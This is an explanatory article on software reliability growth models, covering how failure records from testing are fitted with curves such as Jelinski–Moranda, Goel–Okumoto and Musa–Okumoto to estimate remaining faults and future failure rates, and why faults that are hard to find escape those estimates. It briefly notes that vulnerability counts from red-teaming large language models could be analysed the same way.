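# Software reliability growth models and the estimation of undiscovered flaws

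## What a reliability growth model takes in and what it estimates

A software reliability growth model is a statistical model that uses the record of a program's failures during testing to estimate how reliable the program has become. Testers run the program, note when it fails and repair the defect behind each failure. If the repairs work, failures become less frequent. The model fits a curve to the failure record and extends it to estimate how many defects remain and how soon the next one will appear. Software engineers have used such models since the early 1970s, mostly to decide when a product has had enough testing.

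*Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) gives the standard definition of reliability as the probability that software will run without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. The environment matters because the same program may run for months in one office and fail every day in another, depending on which features people use. Engineers describe the environment with an operational profile, which lists the operations the software can carry out and how likely each one is. Growth models don't use the structure of the code, so *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) classes them all as "black box" models.

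### Failures and faults

A failure is an event in which the program does something it should not, such as crashing or printing a wrong total. A fault, also called a bug or defect, is the flaw in the program that causes the failure. One fault can cause many failures. Karanta (2006), in *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation*, describes a fault as dormant between failures. According to Lyu, each fault has a "fail set" of inputs that trigger it, and the program fails whenever it receives one of them. Suppose that a payroll program mishandles 29 February. Ten clerks who enter that date will produce ten failures from the same fault. If the firm then starts a product for which staff enter the date every morning, a rare failure becomes a daily one even though the code is unchanged.

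An estimate of the faults remaining therefore needs a record with one entry per fault. Engineers can get one by repairing each fault before it causes a second failure, or by leaving repeat failures out of the count, as Musa and Ackerman (1989) do in *Quantifying Software Validation*. The counting rule can change the estimate greatly. *Quantitative Software Reliability Analysis of Computer Codes Relevant to Nuclear Safety* (Mueller and colleagues, 1981) reproduces a case in which analysts counted the software errors in one set of problem reports in four ways. The number of errors found ranged from 1,138 to 2,707, and the estimated total, including errors not yet found, ranged from 1,348 to 3,958.

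### The record and the clock

The record lists either the times between failures or the number of failures in each period. Lyu tabulates the same 24 failures both ways. The first failure comes after half an hour, the second 1.2 hours later and the third 2.8 hours after that, and the final gap is 10.7 hours. The counts for successive eight-hour periods are 4, 4, 3, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Anyone who has the gaps can work out the counts, but Mueller and colleagues point out that the reverse is not possible, because the counts don't include when in each period the failures occurred. Lyu works around this by assigning the failures random times within each period and then checking that the model still fits.

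Either form needs a measure of time. The two main options are calendar time, which passes whether or not the program is in use, and execution time, which counts only the time the processor spends running it. Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, built a model on execution time, with a separate step to convert the results into dates for a schedule. Musa's reason, given in a survey of the field, was that the stress that makes software fail depends on processor time rather than calendar time.

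One of Musa's records, reprinted by Mueller and colleagues, shows how much calendar time and execution time can differ. The program failed on day 34 of testing and did not fail again until day 42. The processor had run it for only 15 seconds in between, so the eight-day gap is little evidence that the program had become more reliable. Lyu cites substantial evidence that growth models work better with execution time, though many published models still use calendar time or don't state which they use. If execution time wasn't measured, the number of test cases, transactions or staff hours can be used instead.

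### From a record to a curve

A discovery curve plots the cumulative number of distinct flaws found against time or testing effort. If each of Lyu's 24 failures came from a different fault, the curve reaches 11 after 24 hours, 21 after 48 hours and 24 after 72 hours. The slope of the expected curve is the failure intensity, which is the expected number of failures per unit of time at a given moment. The program failed about 0.46 times an hour over the first 24 hours and about 0.13 times an hour over the last 24. Reliability growth is this fall in failure intensity as testers find and remove faults. The program failed 11 times in the first 24 hours and 10 times in the second, so the data showed almost no reliability growth until the last 24 hours.

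The word "expected" is needed because both the inputs and their timing are random. Most growth models represent this randomness with a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at some average rate. Musa and Ackerman compare software failures to phone calls reaching a switchboard, or taxis breaking down in a city. If the rate at the end of Lyu's record, one failure every eight hours, continues to hold, the next eight hours have a 37 percent chance of no failures, a 37 percent chance of exactly one and a 26 percent chance of two or more. Eight hours without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the software has improved.

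The failure rate should fall during testing as developers repair flaws, so modellers often use a non-homogeneous Poisson process (NHPP), in which the rate changes over time in a prescribed way. The modeller chooses the shape of the curve for cumulative failures. Some curves level off at a fixed total, while others keep rising ever more slowly. Each shape has two or three unknown parameters, such as the initial failure intensity. Modellers usually estimate these by maximum likelihood, using a computer to search for the values that would have made the observed record most probable. This finds the best curve of the chosen shape, but the shape itself remains an assumption.

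### Three outputs

The fitted curve yields three estimates: the number of faults remaining, the time to the next failure, and the further testing needed to reach a reliability target. Musa and Ackerman report all three for a project with 98 failures in 11.03 hours of processor time. The most likely total was 105, with 95 percent confidence limits of 101 and 115, so about 7 failures remained. The current failure intensity, adjusted from test conditions to ordinary use, was 0.85 failures per hour of processor time, which put the next failure about 70 minutes away. Reaching the release target would take another 4.93 hours of testing and produce 5 more failures.

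The project appears to be the one that Mueller and colleagues list as Musa's "System 1", because the first four gaps between failures match and the first 98 failures also take 11 hours. Testing of System 1 continued to 136 failures. The program reached the predicted total of 105 within another 1.6 hours, and it failed 24 times in the 4.93 hours for which the model had predicted 5 failures. The confidence limits did not protect against this error, because such limits measure only how far chance could have moved the estimate if the model's assumptions are true.

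The total number of faults is hard to estimate precisely, even from simulated data. *Development and Evaluation of Software Reliability Estimators*, a University of Utah study from the 1970s, simulated a program with 60 faults and stopped the test at the fiftieth, so that 10 remained. It repeated this 1,000 times for each method of estimation. The median estimate of the total was very close to 60, but single estimates varied widely. Some exceeded 100, which would mean that more than 50 faults remained instead of 10. Estimates of the mean time to the next failure varied much less. The least variable came from models that do not estimate a total, although these estimates tended to be too low. For one such model, every estimate fell between 0.23 and 1.75, where the true value was 1.0.

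According to the Utah researchers, the time to the next failure depends on the current failure rate, which the recent record shows fairly directly. The number of faults remaining depends on how fast that rate is changing, and random noise distorts estimates of the change much more than estimates of the rate itself. Estimating the remaining faults also requires assuming that the rate will keep falling in the same way until none are left. A model can therefore be right about the next failure and badly wrong about the number of faults left. The accuracy of the third output falls somewhere between, depending on how far the target is below the current failure intensity.

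Fitting past failures well, forecasting the near future well and correctly counting the remaining flaws therefore each need separate evidence. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) gives the example of a curve fitted to 14 days of failures from an IBM program. The curve only gets steeper during those 14 days, but when extended to 21 days it starts to flatten at about day 14.55, just after the observations end. The flattening follows correctly from the formula, but none of the observations show it.

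### Origins and use

Growth models came to software from hardware. Lyu traces them to a model that Northrop Aircraft developed in 1956 to track how complex systems improved as engineers corrected their designs. Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first versions for software in 1972. It assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, each equally likely to cause a failure. Musa's execution-time model followed in 1975. *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (Goel and Okumoto, 1979) then described failures as a non-homogeneous Poisson process. The three models start from somewhat different assumptions, but Pai notes that their expected curves are mathematically equivalent.

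Managers wanted the models mainly to decide when to ship. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, written at the computer maker Tandem, used system test data to predict how many defects remained, as an indication of whether the software was ready for customers. If the release date is fixed, Musa and Ackerman suggest predicting the product's failure intensity on that date, then adjusting the schedule or renegotiating with the customer if the figure is too high. As recently as 2025, *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* reviewed eight of the models in a study of how to forecast outages in machine-learning services.

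Developers and outside testers now record failures in large language models, the AI systems that generate text, through red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws before others do. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "Discovery Rate", the number of unique validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time. This rate is the slope of a discovery curve, so a growth model could be fitted to the data. In the classical models, however, the flaws counted are faults that a programmer can locate and remove, in a program that otherwise stays much the same. Red-team findings may not fit these models, because it is unclear what counts as one flaw and developers keep retraining the language model.

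## Models that assume a fixed number of faults

The earliest growth models assume that a program contains a fixed number of faults when testing begins, and that testing and repair only reduce that number. As the faults run out, testers find fewer of them per hour, and analysts can use the speed of this decline to estimate how many faults there were originally and how many remain. For instance, if 40 repairs cut the failure rate in half, and every fault contributes equally to that rate, the program began with 80 faults. Real records are harder to interpret because failures occur at random times, which can hide the decline.

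### The Jelinski–Moranda model

Jelinski and Moranda's model has two unknowns, the number of faults at the start, N, and the detection rate, φ. The detection rate is the chance per unit of testing time that a particular fault causes a failure. It is the same for every fault and stays constant throughout the test. If φ is 0.01 per hour, each undiscovered fault has about a 1 percent chance of causing a failure in the next hour, however long it has gone undetected.

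With N faults present, the program as a whole fails at a rate of Nφ. Once testers have repaired the first fault, the rate drops to (N − 1)φ. The rate before the i-th failure is therefore

φ(N − i + 1)

and the average wait for that failure is one divided by this rate. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, describes the result as a step function, since the rate is level between failures and falls by φ at each repair. Suppose that a program starts with 100 faults and φ is 0.01 per hour. The first failure takes one hour on average, the fifty-first takes two hours and the last takes 100 hours. Testers should expect to spend about 69 hours finding half of the faults and about 519 hours finding all of them.

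Each wait follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of waiting longer than x hours is e^(−rate × x). When the average wait is two hours, the next failure has a 5 percent chance of taking more than six hours.

### Estimating N

Let x₁, x₂, … xₙ be the times between the first n failures. For any proposed values of N and φ, the likelihood measures how probable those gaps would have been. Because the gaps are independent, it is the product of one term for each gap:

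L(N, φ) = ∏ φ(N − i + 1) · e^(−φ(N − i + 1)xᵢ), for i = 1 to n

Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, finds the maximum by taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero for each unknown in turn. For φ this gives

φ = n / Σ(N − i + 1)xᵢ

The denominator is a total of fault-hours. Ten faults present for two hours contribute 20 fault-hours, so φ is the number of failures per fault-hour of testing. Substituting this into the equation for N gives

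Σ 1/(N − i + 1) = n · Σxᵢ / Σ(N − i + 1)xᵢ

No rearrangement isolates N, so a computer searches for the value that balances the two sides.

Lyu tabulates 24 failures over 70.7 hours. For these data, the two sides balance at almost exactly N = 29, which would leave five faults undiscovered. The estimated detection rate is 0.024 per hour for each fault, so the five together would produce a failure about every 8.4 hours. But the 95 percent limits on N, set in the usual way by comparing the likelihood of each total with that of the best one, are 24 and about 110. The number of faults remaining could therefore be zero or more than 80.

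The best estimate also moves a great deal as the record grows. Repeating the calculation at earlier points in the same test gives these results:

| Failures so far | Hours of testing | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24.0 | 22 | 11 |
| 15 | 29.2 | infinite | infinite |
| 19 | 39.6 | 92 | 73 |
| 20 | 44.1 | 50 | 30 |
| 22 | 52.8 | 38 | 16 |
| 24 | 70.7 | 29 | 5 |

A single gap of 4.5 hours, between the nineteenth and twentieth failures, almost halved the estimated total. The estimate of 22 after the first day was too low, because testers went on to record 24 failures.

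### When the estimate is infinite

The infinite estimate after 15 failures is not a fault in the computer's search. Littlewood and Verrall (1981), in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability*, gave a simple condition that a record must meet before the likelihood has its maximum at a finite N:

Σ(i − 1)xᵢ / Σ(i − 1) > Σxᵢ / n

The right-hand side is the ordinary average of the gaps. The left-hand side is a weighted average in which the first gap has weight 0, the second 1, the third 2 and so on. The weighted average is larger only if later gaps tend to be longer than earlier ones. Abdel-Ghaly gives the same condition as an upward slope in the straight line fitted by least squares to the gaps in order.

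After 15 of Lyu's failures, the weighted average was 1.91 hours and the ordinary average was 1.95. The later gaps were slightly shorter, so the data showed no sign that faults were running out. The likelihood then keeps rising as N grows and φ shrinks, while their product, the overall failure rate, approaches a fixed value. The model fits best with an infinite number of faults, in which case repairs don't change the failure rate. After all 24 failures, the weighted average was 3.77 hours and the ordinary average was 2.95, so the estimate of N was finite.

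Littlewood and Verrall concluded that many of the model's nonsensical results came from applying it to data in which reliability was declining. According to Abdel-Ghaly, they recommended checking the condition first and estimating N only if the data meet it. The check is worth making, but data can fail it by chance, making the estimate infinite, even when a program has a finite number of faults and testers are steadily removing them. Berchenko (2026) calculated in *Nuisance structure and the detection boundary for population size* that if a program has 10,000 faults and testers have removed 1,000, the estimate is infinite about 18 percent of the time.

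That figure seems high for a test that has removed a tenth of the faults, but removing a tenth lowers the failure rate by only a tenth. The second 500 gaps in such a record should be about 5 percent longer than the first 500, while chance alone shifts the ratio between the two halves by about 6 percent. Berchenko's approximate formula for the probability of an infinite estimate after m failures is

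Φ(−m^(3/2) / (√12 · N))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is a small fraction of N. It follows that the number of failures needed to see the decline grows in proportion to N^(2/3). A program with eight times as many faults needs four times as many failures. If the supply really is endless, the estimate is infinite exactly half the time, however long the record. The other half of the time the method returns a finite number of faults for a supply that has no limit. A finite estimate is therefore weak evidence on its own that the set is finite.

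Researchers have disagreed about what to do with infinite estimates. Lyu reports that Meinhold and Singpurwalla blamed the method of inference rather than the model. One alternative is a Bayesian version of the model, which starts from a prior distribution for the unknown quantities and updates it with the data. *A Bayesian modification to the Jelinski-Moranda software reliability growth model* (Littlewood and Sofer, 1987) uses this approach and reports that it sometimes improves on the original. Both versions tended to give optimistic answers, however, which the paper attributes to an implausible assumption that they share.

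Berchenko objects to such remedies because a cap on N, or an unreported prior, adds no information and only moves the problem elsewhere. The paper recommends a confidence interval with no upper limit whenever the data cannot rule out an infinite number of faults. This seems better for estimating the number of faults left, because it keeps a prior belief about the total from being mistaken for a measurement. A Bayesian forecast of the next failure is easier to defend, since it can soon be checked against the times between the next few failures.

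The estimated total can also be too low. Lyu notes that it is sometimes almost equal to the number of failures already seen, which suggests that the program is nearly free of faults. This happens when the last few gaps between failures are unusually long. A low estimate is harder to recognize as an error than an infinite one, because an analyst could easily believe that only one or two faults remain.

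### The Goel–Okumoto model

Goel and Okumoto's model starts from an assumption about averages: the number of faults that testers should expect to find in a short interval is proportional to the number still undiscovered. *E-Notes on Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of course notes, shows how the curve follows. Let m(t) be the expected number of faults found by time t, a the expected total and b the constant of proportionality. Over a short interval Δt,

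m(t + Δt) − m(t) = b(a − m(t))Δt

Dividing by Δt and letting the interval shrink turns this into a differential equation, m′(t) = b(a − m(t)). Since testers have found nothing at time zero, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

This curve rises steeply at first and levels off at a. Its slope, the failure intensity, is ab·e^(−bt), and the expected number of faults remaining is a·e^(−bt). The intensity is b times the number remaining, so both halve every 0.69/b units of time. In the notes, fitting the curve to a record of 30 failures gives a = 57 and b = 0.0008. On those figures, 27 faults remain, and testers would find half of them in the next 870 or so units of testing time.

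The assumption about averages explains the shape of the curve, but Abdel-Ghaly points out that it does not explain why the failures should form a Poisson process. A more satisfying derivation begins with the Jelinski–Moranda model, in which each fault has a probability of 1 − e^(−φt) of being found by time t. The number found is like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin, and its average is N(1 − e^(−φt)). Suppose that N varies from one program to another and follows a Poisson distribution with average a. If a Poisson number of objects falls at random into two piles, the size of each pile also follows a Poisson distribution, and the two sizes are independent. The number of faults found by time t therefore has a Poisson distribution with average a(1 − e^(−φt)). This is the Goel–Okumoto model, with φ in place of b.

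The two models differ in how they treat an unexpected number of discoveries. Suppose a program has N = 100 in the Jelinski–Moranda model and a = 100 in the Goel–Okumoto model, and testers have found 60 faults by the time they were expected to have found 50. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, exactly 40 remain. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the expected number remaining is still 50, because the extra ten discoveries could equally be a sign that the program started with more faults than average. Between failures, the failure rate stays constant in the Jelinski–Moranda model but falls continuously in the Goel–Okumoto model, because each hour without a failure makes it more likely that the program started with few faults.

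A single test record can't show whether the Jelinski–Moranda or the Goel–Okumoto model is correct. The record comes from one program with one value of N, whether or not that value came from a Poisson distribution, so any record that the Goel–Okumoto model could produce is also possible under the Jelinski–Moranda model for some N. Analysts would need records from many comparable programs to see how N varies and tell the models apart. Lyu cites a more general result by Miller, who showed that one record cannot distinguish between several broad types of model that share the same expected curve. The choice between these two models matters little in practice, but a good fit cannot confirm a model's account of the faults, even when its curve is right.

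### Musa's basic execution-time model

Musa's basic model uses the same curve but counts processor time. Littlewood and Sofer note that authors often cite the Jelinski–Moranda model under Musa's name.

Whether time is measured as calendar time or execution time affects the estimate because the model treats every long gap between failures as a sign that faults are running out. In calendar time, the eight-day gap in Musa's System 1 record would look like strong evidence that few faults remained, although the program barely ran during it.

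Musa also gave the detection rate a physical meaning. Pai writes it as φ = K × f. The linear execution frequency, f, is the number of times per second that the processor could run through all the program's instructions. The fault exposure ratio, K, is the average number of failures that each remaining fault causes in one such run. Doubling the processor's speed doubles f, so testers should find the same faults in half the processor time. If engineers know K from earlier projects, they can calculate φ from the program's size and the processor's speed before seeing any failures.

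The formula for faults remaining reproduces Musa and Ackerman's published forecast. They estimated 105 faults in total, with 7 remaining after 11.03 hours of testing, so 7 = 105 · e^(−11.03b) and b is about 0.246 per hour. After another 4.93 hours of testing, the formula gives about 2 remaining faults, which matches the 5 further failures they predicted.

### An example with two test periods

The arithmetic is simplest when testers record only how many faults they found in each of two equal periods. Call the counts n₁ and n₂, and let q be the fraction of the faults present at the start of a period that survive it. The Goel–Okumoto model gives an expected count of a(1 − q) in the first period and aq(1 − q) in the second. Dividing the second by the first leaves q, so the estimate of q is n₂/n₁. The rest follows:

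total faults: a = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

faults remaining after both periods: aq² = n₂² / (n₁ − n₂)

expected count in a third period: n₂² / n₁

Suppose that testers find 60 faults in the first period and 40 in the second. The model estimates that each period removes a third of the remaining faults, that there were 180 at the start and that 80 are left. If the pattern continued, the testers would need 11 more periods to bring the expected number remaining below one. If they had found 50 in the second period, the estimate of the number remaining would be 250. If they had found 60 again, the formula would divide by zero and give no finite estimate. Abdel-Ghaly proves a condition for a finite estimate from records of this kind, equivalent to the one for gaps. For two equal periods, it reduces to n₁ > n₂, meaning that testers must find more faults in the first period than in the second.

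Chance alone can produce differences of this size. A Poisson count with an average of 40 typically varies by about 6, the square root of 40, in either direction. The table keeps the first count at 60 and changes only the second.

| Found in second period | Estimated total | Estimated remaining | Expected in third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 138 | 44 | 19 |
| 40 | 180 | 80 | 27 |
| 46 | 257 | 151 | 35 |
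| 50 | 360 | 250 | 42 |
| 60 | no finite value | no finite value | 60 |

Ordinary variation in the second count moves the estimated number of faults remaining from roughly 44 to 151, a factor of more than three, but moves the forecast for the third period only from 19 to 35, a factor of less than two. The estimate of faults remaining is more sensitive because its formula divides by n₁ − n₂, a small difference between two uncertain counts, while the forecast divides by n₁, which is large. If the testers find 60 faults in each period, the total has no finite estimate, but 60 is still a reasonable forecast for the next period.

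These ranges understate the uncertainty because the first count varies too. If the true averages are 60 and 40, the second count equals or exceeds the first about one time in forty. If they are 60 and 50, this happens nearly one time in five. Testers can't see this uncertainty in the fit, because two counts determine two unknowns exactly and the curve passes through both points even if the model is wrong. They need counts from at least a third period to test the model.

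### The assumptions

All three models depend on five assumptions, and Lyu and Pai give similar lists.

- The set of faults is finite, and testing begins after it is complete. Without this assumption there is no total to estimate. Other growth models, such as the logarithmic model by Musa and Okumoto, let the expected number of failures rise forever at an ever slower pace.

- Every fault has the same detection rate. Lyu explains that this does not require people to use every feature equally often. A fault that many inputs trigger, in a feature that people rarely use, can have the same rate as a fault that only a few inputs trigger in a popular one. Abdel-Ghaly nevertheless considers equal rates extremely implausible, and if some faults are much harder to find than others, the estimate will tend to miss them.

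- Testers discover faults independently, so finding one does not change the chance of finding another. Tian notes that this implies randomized testing, while real testers often work through a program in a planned order.

- Repair is immediate and perfect. Each failure removes exactly one fault and adds none. Analysts can relax the first part by ignoring repeat failures while a repair is pending, but a repair that introduces a new fault changes the total that the model treats as fixed.

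- Testing does not change. The detection rate stays constant only if testers keep using the program in the same way and with the same intensity. To apply the results after release, customers must also use it much as the testers did.

The last assumption is easy to break without noticing. Suppose that a program has an endless supply of faults and testers find 60 in the first month. In the second month, a third of the team is on holiday and the rest find 40. The two-period formula gives 80 faults remaining, although the count fell only because the team did less testing. Dividing each count by the hours worked would show a constant rate and remove the error.

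If nobody recorded the hours, an analyst can add an unknown trend in effort to the model, but the analysis then needs many more failures. Early in a test, a steady fall in effort and a steady loss of faults produce almost the same pattern of gaps between failures, differing only by a slight curvature. Berchenko shows that with an unknown trend, the number of failures needed to detect that the set of faults is finite grows with N^(4/5) instead of N^(2/3). For a million faults, these powers are about 63,000 and 10,000. Berchenko concludes that when the signs of depletion are weak, recording the testing effort is considerably more useful than refining the analysis afterwards.

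## Why faults that are hard to find escape the estimate

Real faults differ enormously in how easy they are to find, but the fixed-fault models of the previous section treat them all as equally easy. The best-known evidence of this variation comes from Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of the design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. According to Ladkin (2005), a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, which is more than 5,000 years, on average, for a single machine. Customers met these faults only because they ran so many machines. If 5,000 machines run the same program, a fault that causes one failure in 60,000 months will appear about once a year.

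Few other records allow this calculation. Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that most fault data include no measure of how much people used the software. IBM had this measure because it charged customers by machine use.

Testing before release is unlikely to find faults this rare. According to Ladkin, even the best statistical testing can find only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, while a fault that causes one every 60,000 months does so about once in 44 million hours. But each rare fault does little harm to a typical user. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from removing a relatively small number of high-rate faults, which customers find early in a product's life.

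*Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, 1985) reports, citing Adams, that R. W. Phillips of IBM noticed that the number of faults at each failure rate was proportional to an inverse power of that rate. The lower the rate, the more faults had it. The paper also describes experiments in which Nagel restored programs to their original state and debugged them again, 50 times each, to estimate each fault's failure rate. From highest to lowest, the rates formed a roughly geometric sequence, each a constant fraction of the one before. The fraction differed between programmers, so measurements from one program cannot be used to estimate the unseen faults in another.

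### What an equal-rate model misses

Suppose a program contains 50 easy faults, each with a detection rate of 0.02 per hour, and 50 hard ones, each with a rate of 0.0005. Testers work in periods of 50 hours. An analyst fits the Goel–Okumoto curve to the first two periods and extends it. The table gives the expected number of faults found, ignoring chance variation.

| Period | Easy faults found | Hard faults found | Total found | Equal-rate curve |
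|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 1.2 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.007 |

After two periods the testers have found about 46 of the 100 faults, so about 54 remain. The fitted curve levels off at a total of 54, which would leave only 8. Its forecast for the third period is still almost right, because most of the faults found in that period are easy ones. By the tenth period the easy faults are gone, and the testers find hard ones at about 140 times the forecast rate.

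The error always runs in the same direction. An equal-rate model estimates the total from the speed at which discoveries slow down. In the Goel–Okumoto model the failure intensity starts at ab and at first falls by ab² per unit of time, so squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second gives the total, a. When the rates λ₁, λ₂, … differ, the intensity starts at Σλᵢ and at first falls by Σλᵢ². The same calculation then gives

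(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

which equals the number of faults if all the rates are equal and is smaller if they are not. For the example program it comes to 52.5. Without the 50 hard faults it would be exactly 50, so the hard half of the program's faults adds only 2.5 to the estimate.

Lyu defends the equal-rate Goel–Okumoto curve as a first approximation for any program with a finite number of faults. It is the first term when the expected curve for unequal rates is written as a series around their average. This may help to explain the curve's success in practice. But the next term is proportional to the variance of the rates, and the IBM figures suggest that this variance is very large. The defence is stronger for forecasts over the next few weeks than for estimates of the number of faults left.

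### Models with unequal rates

Littlewood's 1981 model keeps a fixed number of faults N but draws each fault's rate at random from a gamma distribution with shape parameter α and a second parameter β, so the average rate is α/β. The rates are nearly equal when α is large, but when it is small, a few faults have high rates and most have rates close to zero.

A fault with rate λ escapes t hours of testing with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives (1 + t/β)^(−α), so the expected number of faults found is

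m(t) = N(1 − (1 + t/β)^(−α))

The curve levels off at N, but this can take a very long time. Finding 90 percent of the faults takes 3.3 times as long as finding half of them when the rates are equal, and 33 times as long when α = 0.5.

The average rate of the faults still undiscovered also falls during testing, from α/β to α/(β + t), because a fault that has survived a long test probably has a low rate. Early repairs therefore improve the program more than later ones. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, by contrast, the last repair lowers the failure rate by as much as the first.

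An earlier model, published by Littlewood and Verrall in 1973, does not count faults at all. It describes the gaps between failures directly. Each gap follows an exponential distribution whose rate is itself random, with a gamma distribution that shifts towards lower rates as failures accumulate. A function ψ(i) controls the shift, and Pai explains that it reflects the programmer's quality and the difficulty of the task. The chance that the i-th gap lasts longer than x is

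(1 + x/ψ(i))^(−α)

Because each failure rate is a new random draw, the program may fail more often after a repair than before it, although the gaps between failures generally get longer. If ψ(i) increases linearly, the number of failures eventually grows roughly as the square root of testing time, without limit. Doubling the number then takes about four times as much testing.

Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model of 1984 has no final total either. Its expected curve is

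m(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θt + 1)

where λ₀ is the failure intensity at the start and θ sets how quickly it declines. The slope is λ₀/(λ₀θt + 1), which is the same as λ₀e^(−θm(t)). Each failure found therefore lowers the intensity by about the same percentage rather than by a fixed amount. Suppose that a program starts by failing 10 times an hour and θ is 0.05, so that each repair removes about 5 percent of the remaining intensity. Testers should expect 36 failures in the first 10 hours, 79 in 100 hours, 124 in 1,000 and 170 in 10,000. Every tenfold increase in testing adds about 46.

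Miller showed that most of these models belong to one family, which the paper calls exponential order statistic models. Each fault has its own constant rate and waits an exponentially distributed time to be found, independently of the others. The record of a test consists of those waiting times in order. For any set of rates, the expected curve and its slope are

m(t) = Σ(1 − e^(−λᵢt)) and m′(t) = Σλᵢe^(−λᵢt)

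Equal rates give the Jelinski–Moranda model, and gamma-distributed rates give Littlewood's. If α shrinks towards zero while the number of faults grows, Littlewood's curve becomes the logarithmic one. The logarithmic curve implies about the same number of faults in each tenfold band of rates, such as 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.001 to 0.01, which resembles the geometric pattern in Nagel's experiments. The pattern that Phillips saw at IBM leads to a curve that rises as a power of time. The Littlewood–Verrall model falls outside the family because it treats successive gaps between failures as independent, whereas unequal fault rates make them depend on one another.

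### Finite and infinite models

Lyu calls a model "finite" if the expected number of failures approaches a limit as testing continues forever, and "infinite" if it does not. The Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto and Littlewood models are finite, and the logarithmic model is infinite.

A model is called infinite because its curve has no upper limit, but the program itself may have a finite number of faults. Miller treats an infinite model either as a description of reality or as a convenient approximation to a large but finite set of faults. In the example above, the logarithmic curve would pass 1,000 failures only after about 10²² hours, so its lack of an upper limit would never matter to a tester.

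It matters a great deal to anyone estimating the faults that remain. The previous section used a test that found 60 faults in one period and 40 in the next. Three different curves pass exactly through both results:

| Model | Expected in third period | Expected in tenth period | Remaining after two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | 27 | 1.6 | 80 |
| Littlewood, with α = 1 | 29 | 6.6 | 200 |
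| Musa–Okumoto | 30 | 11 | no limit |

Within the two observed periods, the curves always differ by less than one fault. The third period will not show which model is right, because a count that averages 28 typically varies by about 5. Over periods three to ten, however, the models predict that about 77, 114 and 143 more faults will be found, so a test five times as long as the original would probably show that at least one model is wrong.

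Even the next stretch of testing can be hard to predict if the record is noisy. In *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, Miller (1988) generated about 50 failures over 100 units of time from a process with a constant rate, then drew a straight line and a logarithmic curve through them. The noise in the data was at least as large as the gap between the two, and both would probably have passed a statistical test of fit. Over the next 100 units, the straight line predicts 50 failures and the logarithmic curve about 27.

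A better fit would not show whether the number of faults is finite. Miller notes that when α is close to zero, the logarithmic model may fit data from Littlewood's process better than Littlewood's model does. The better-fitting curve would then rise without limit, even though the program that produced the data had a fixed number of faults.

### Why the record cannot give the number remaining

Suppose someone adds 1,000 faults to a program, each with a rate of one in a million per hour. In 1,000 hours of testing, each has about one chance in a thousand of appearing, so the expected number found is one, and there is a 37 percent chance that none are found. A tester who has found 100 faults cannot tell from the curve whether one of them came from this group, or whether the program has another thousand faults. If the rates were lower, even more faults could go unnoticed. With a million added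 faults, each with a rate of one in a billion per hour, the expected number found would also be one.

Miller proved that the expected curve, if known exactly, determines every fault's rate. But a test gives one random record, in which the effect of the slow faults is far smaller than the noise. Repeating the test from the original program, as Nagel did, would reduce the noise. Fifty repetitions of the 1,000-hour test would still detect slow faults only about 50 times, leaving at least 950 of them undetected.

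To estimate the total number of faults, an analyst must assume something about the ones nobody has found. One option is to assume that the faults' failure rates follow a gamma distribution. The number of rare faults is then inferred from the common ones, but the failure record can't show whether the real rates follow that distribution at the lowest rates.

*Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) presents a method by Ariela Sofer and Miller that avoids choosing a formula. It relies on complete monotonicity, a property shared by every model in the exponential order statistic family. This means that the failure intensity is positive, it falls more and more slowly, and its successive derivatives all alternate in sign. Nearly every curve with this property could come from some set of fault rates.

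The method divides the test into equal intervals and calculates a raw failure rate for each. A computer then finds the sequence of rates closest to the raw ones that obeys the sign rule. In practice, Sofer and Miller apply the rule only to the first three or four orders of differences, because higher orders barely change the result. On simulated data, the estimates of the current failure rate were often less biased than those from widely used formulas.

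Many future curves extend the fitted sequence equally well, so the method gives a highest and a lowest curve instead of a single forecast. Suppose the rate is now 2 failures an hour and is falling by 0.1 each hour. If the rate cannot rise and its decline cannot speed up, the lowest possible curve is a straight line that reaches zero in 20 hours, after about 20 more faults. In the highest, the rate stays at 2 an hour forever. Applying the rule to the third differences lowers the upper curve, but it usually still flattens out above zero. When it does, the failure record gives a minimum for the number of remaining faults but no maximum.

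### A bound on the failure rate

Engineers sometimes need only a limit on how often the program will fail, not the number of faults remaining. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derive a limit that holds regardless of the individual faults' failure rates.

A fault with rate λ adds λ to the program's failure rate for as long as it survives. Since its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), its expected contribution is

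λe^(−λt)

A fault with a high rate has probably gone by then, and a fault with a very low rate contributes little even if it is still there. The worst case lies in between. The slope of the expression with respect to λ is e^(−λt)(1 − λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. Putting that value back gives a maximum contribution of 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure intensity of at most

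N/(et)

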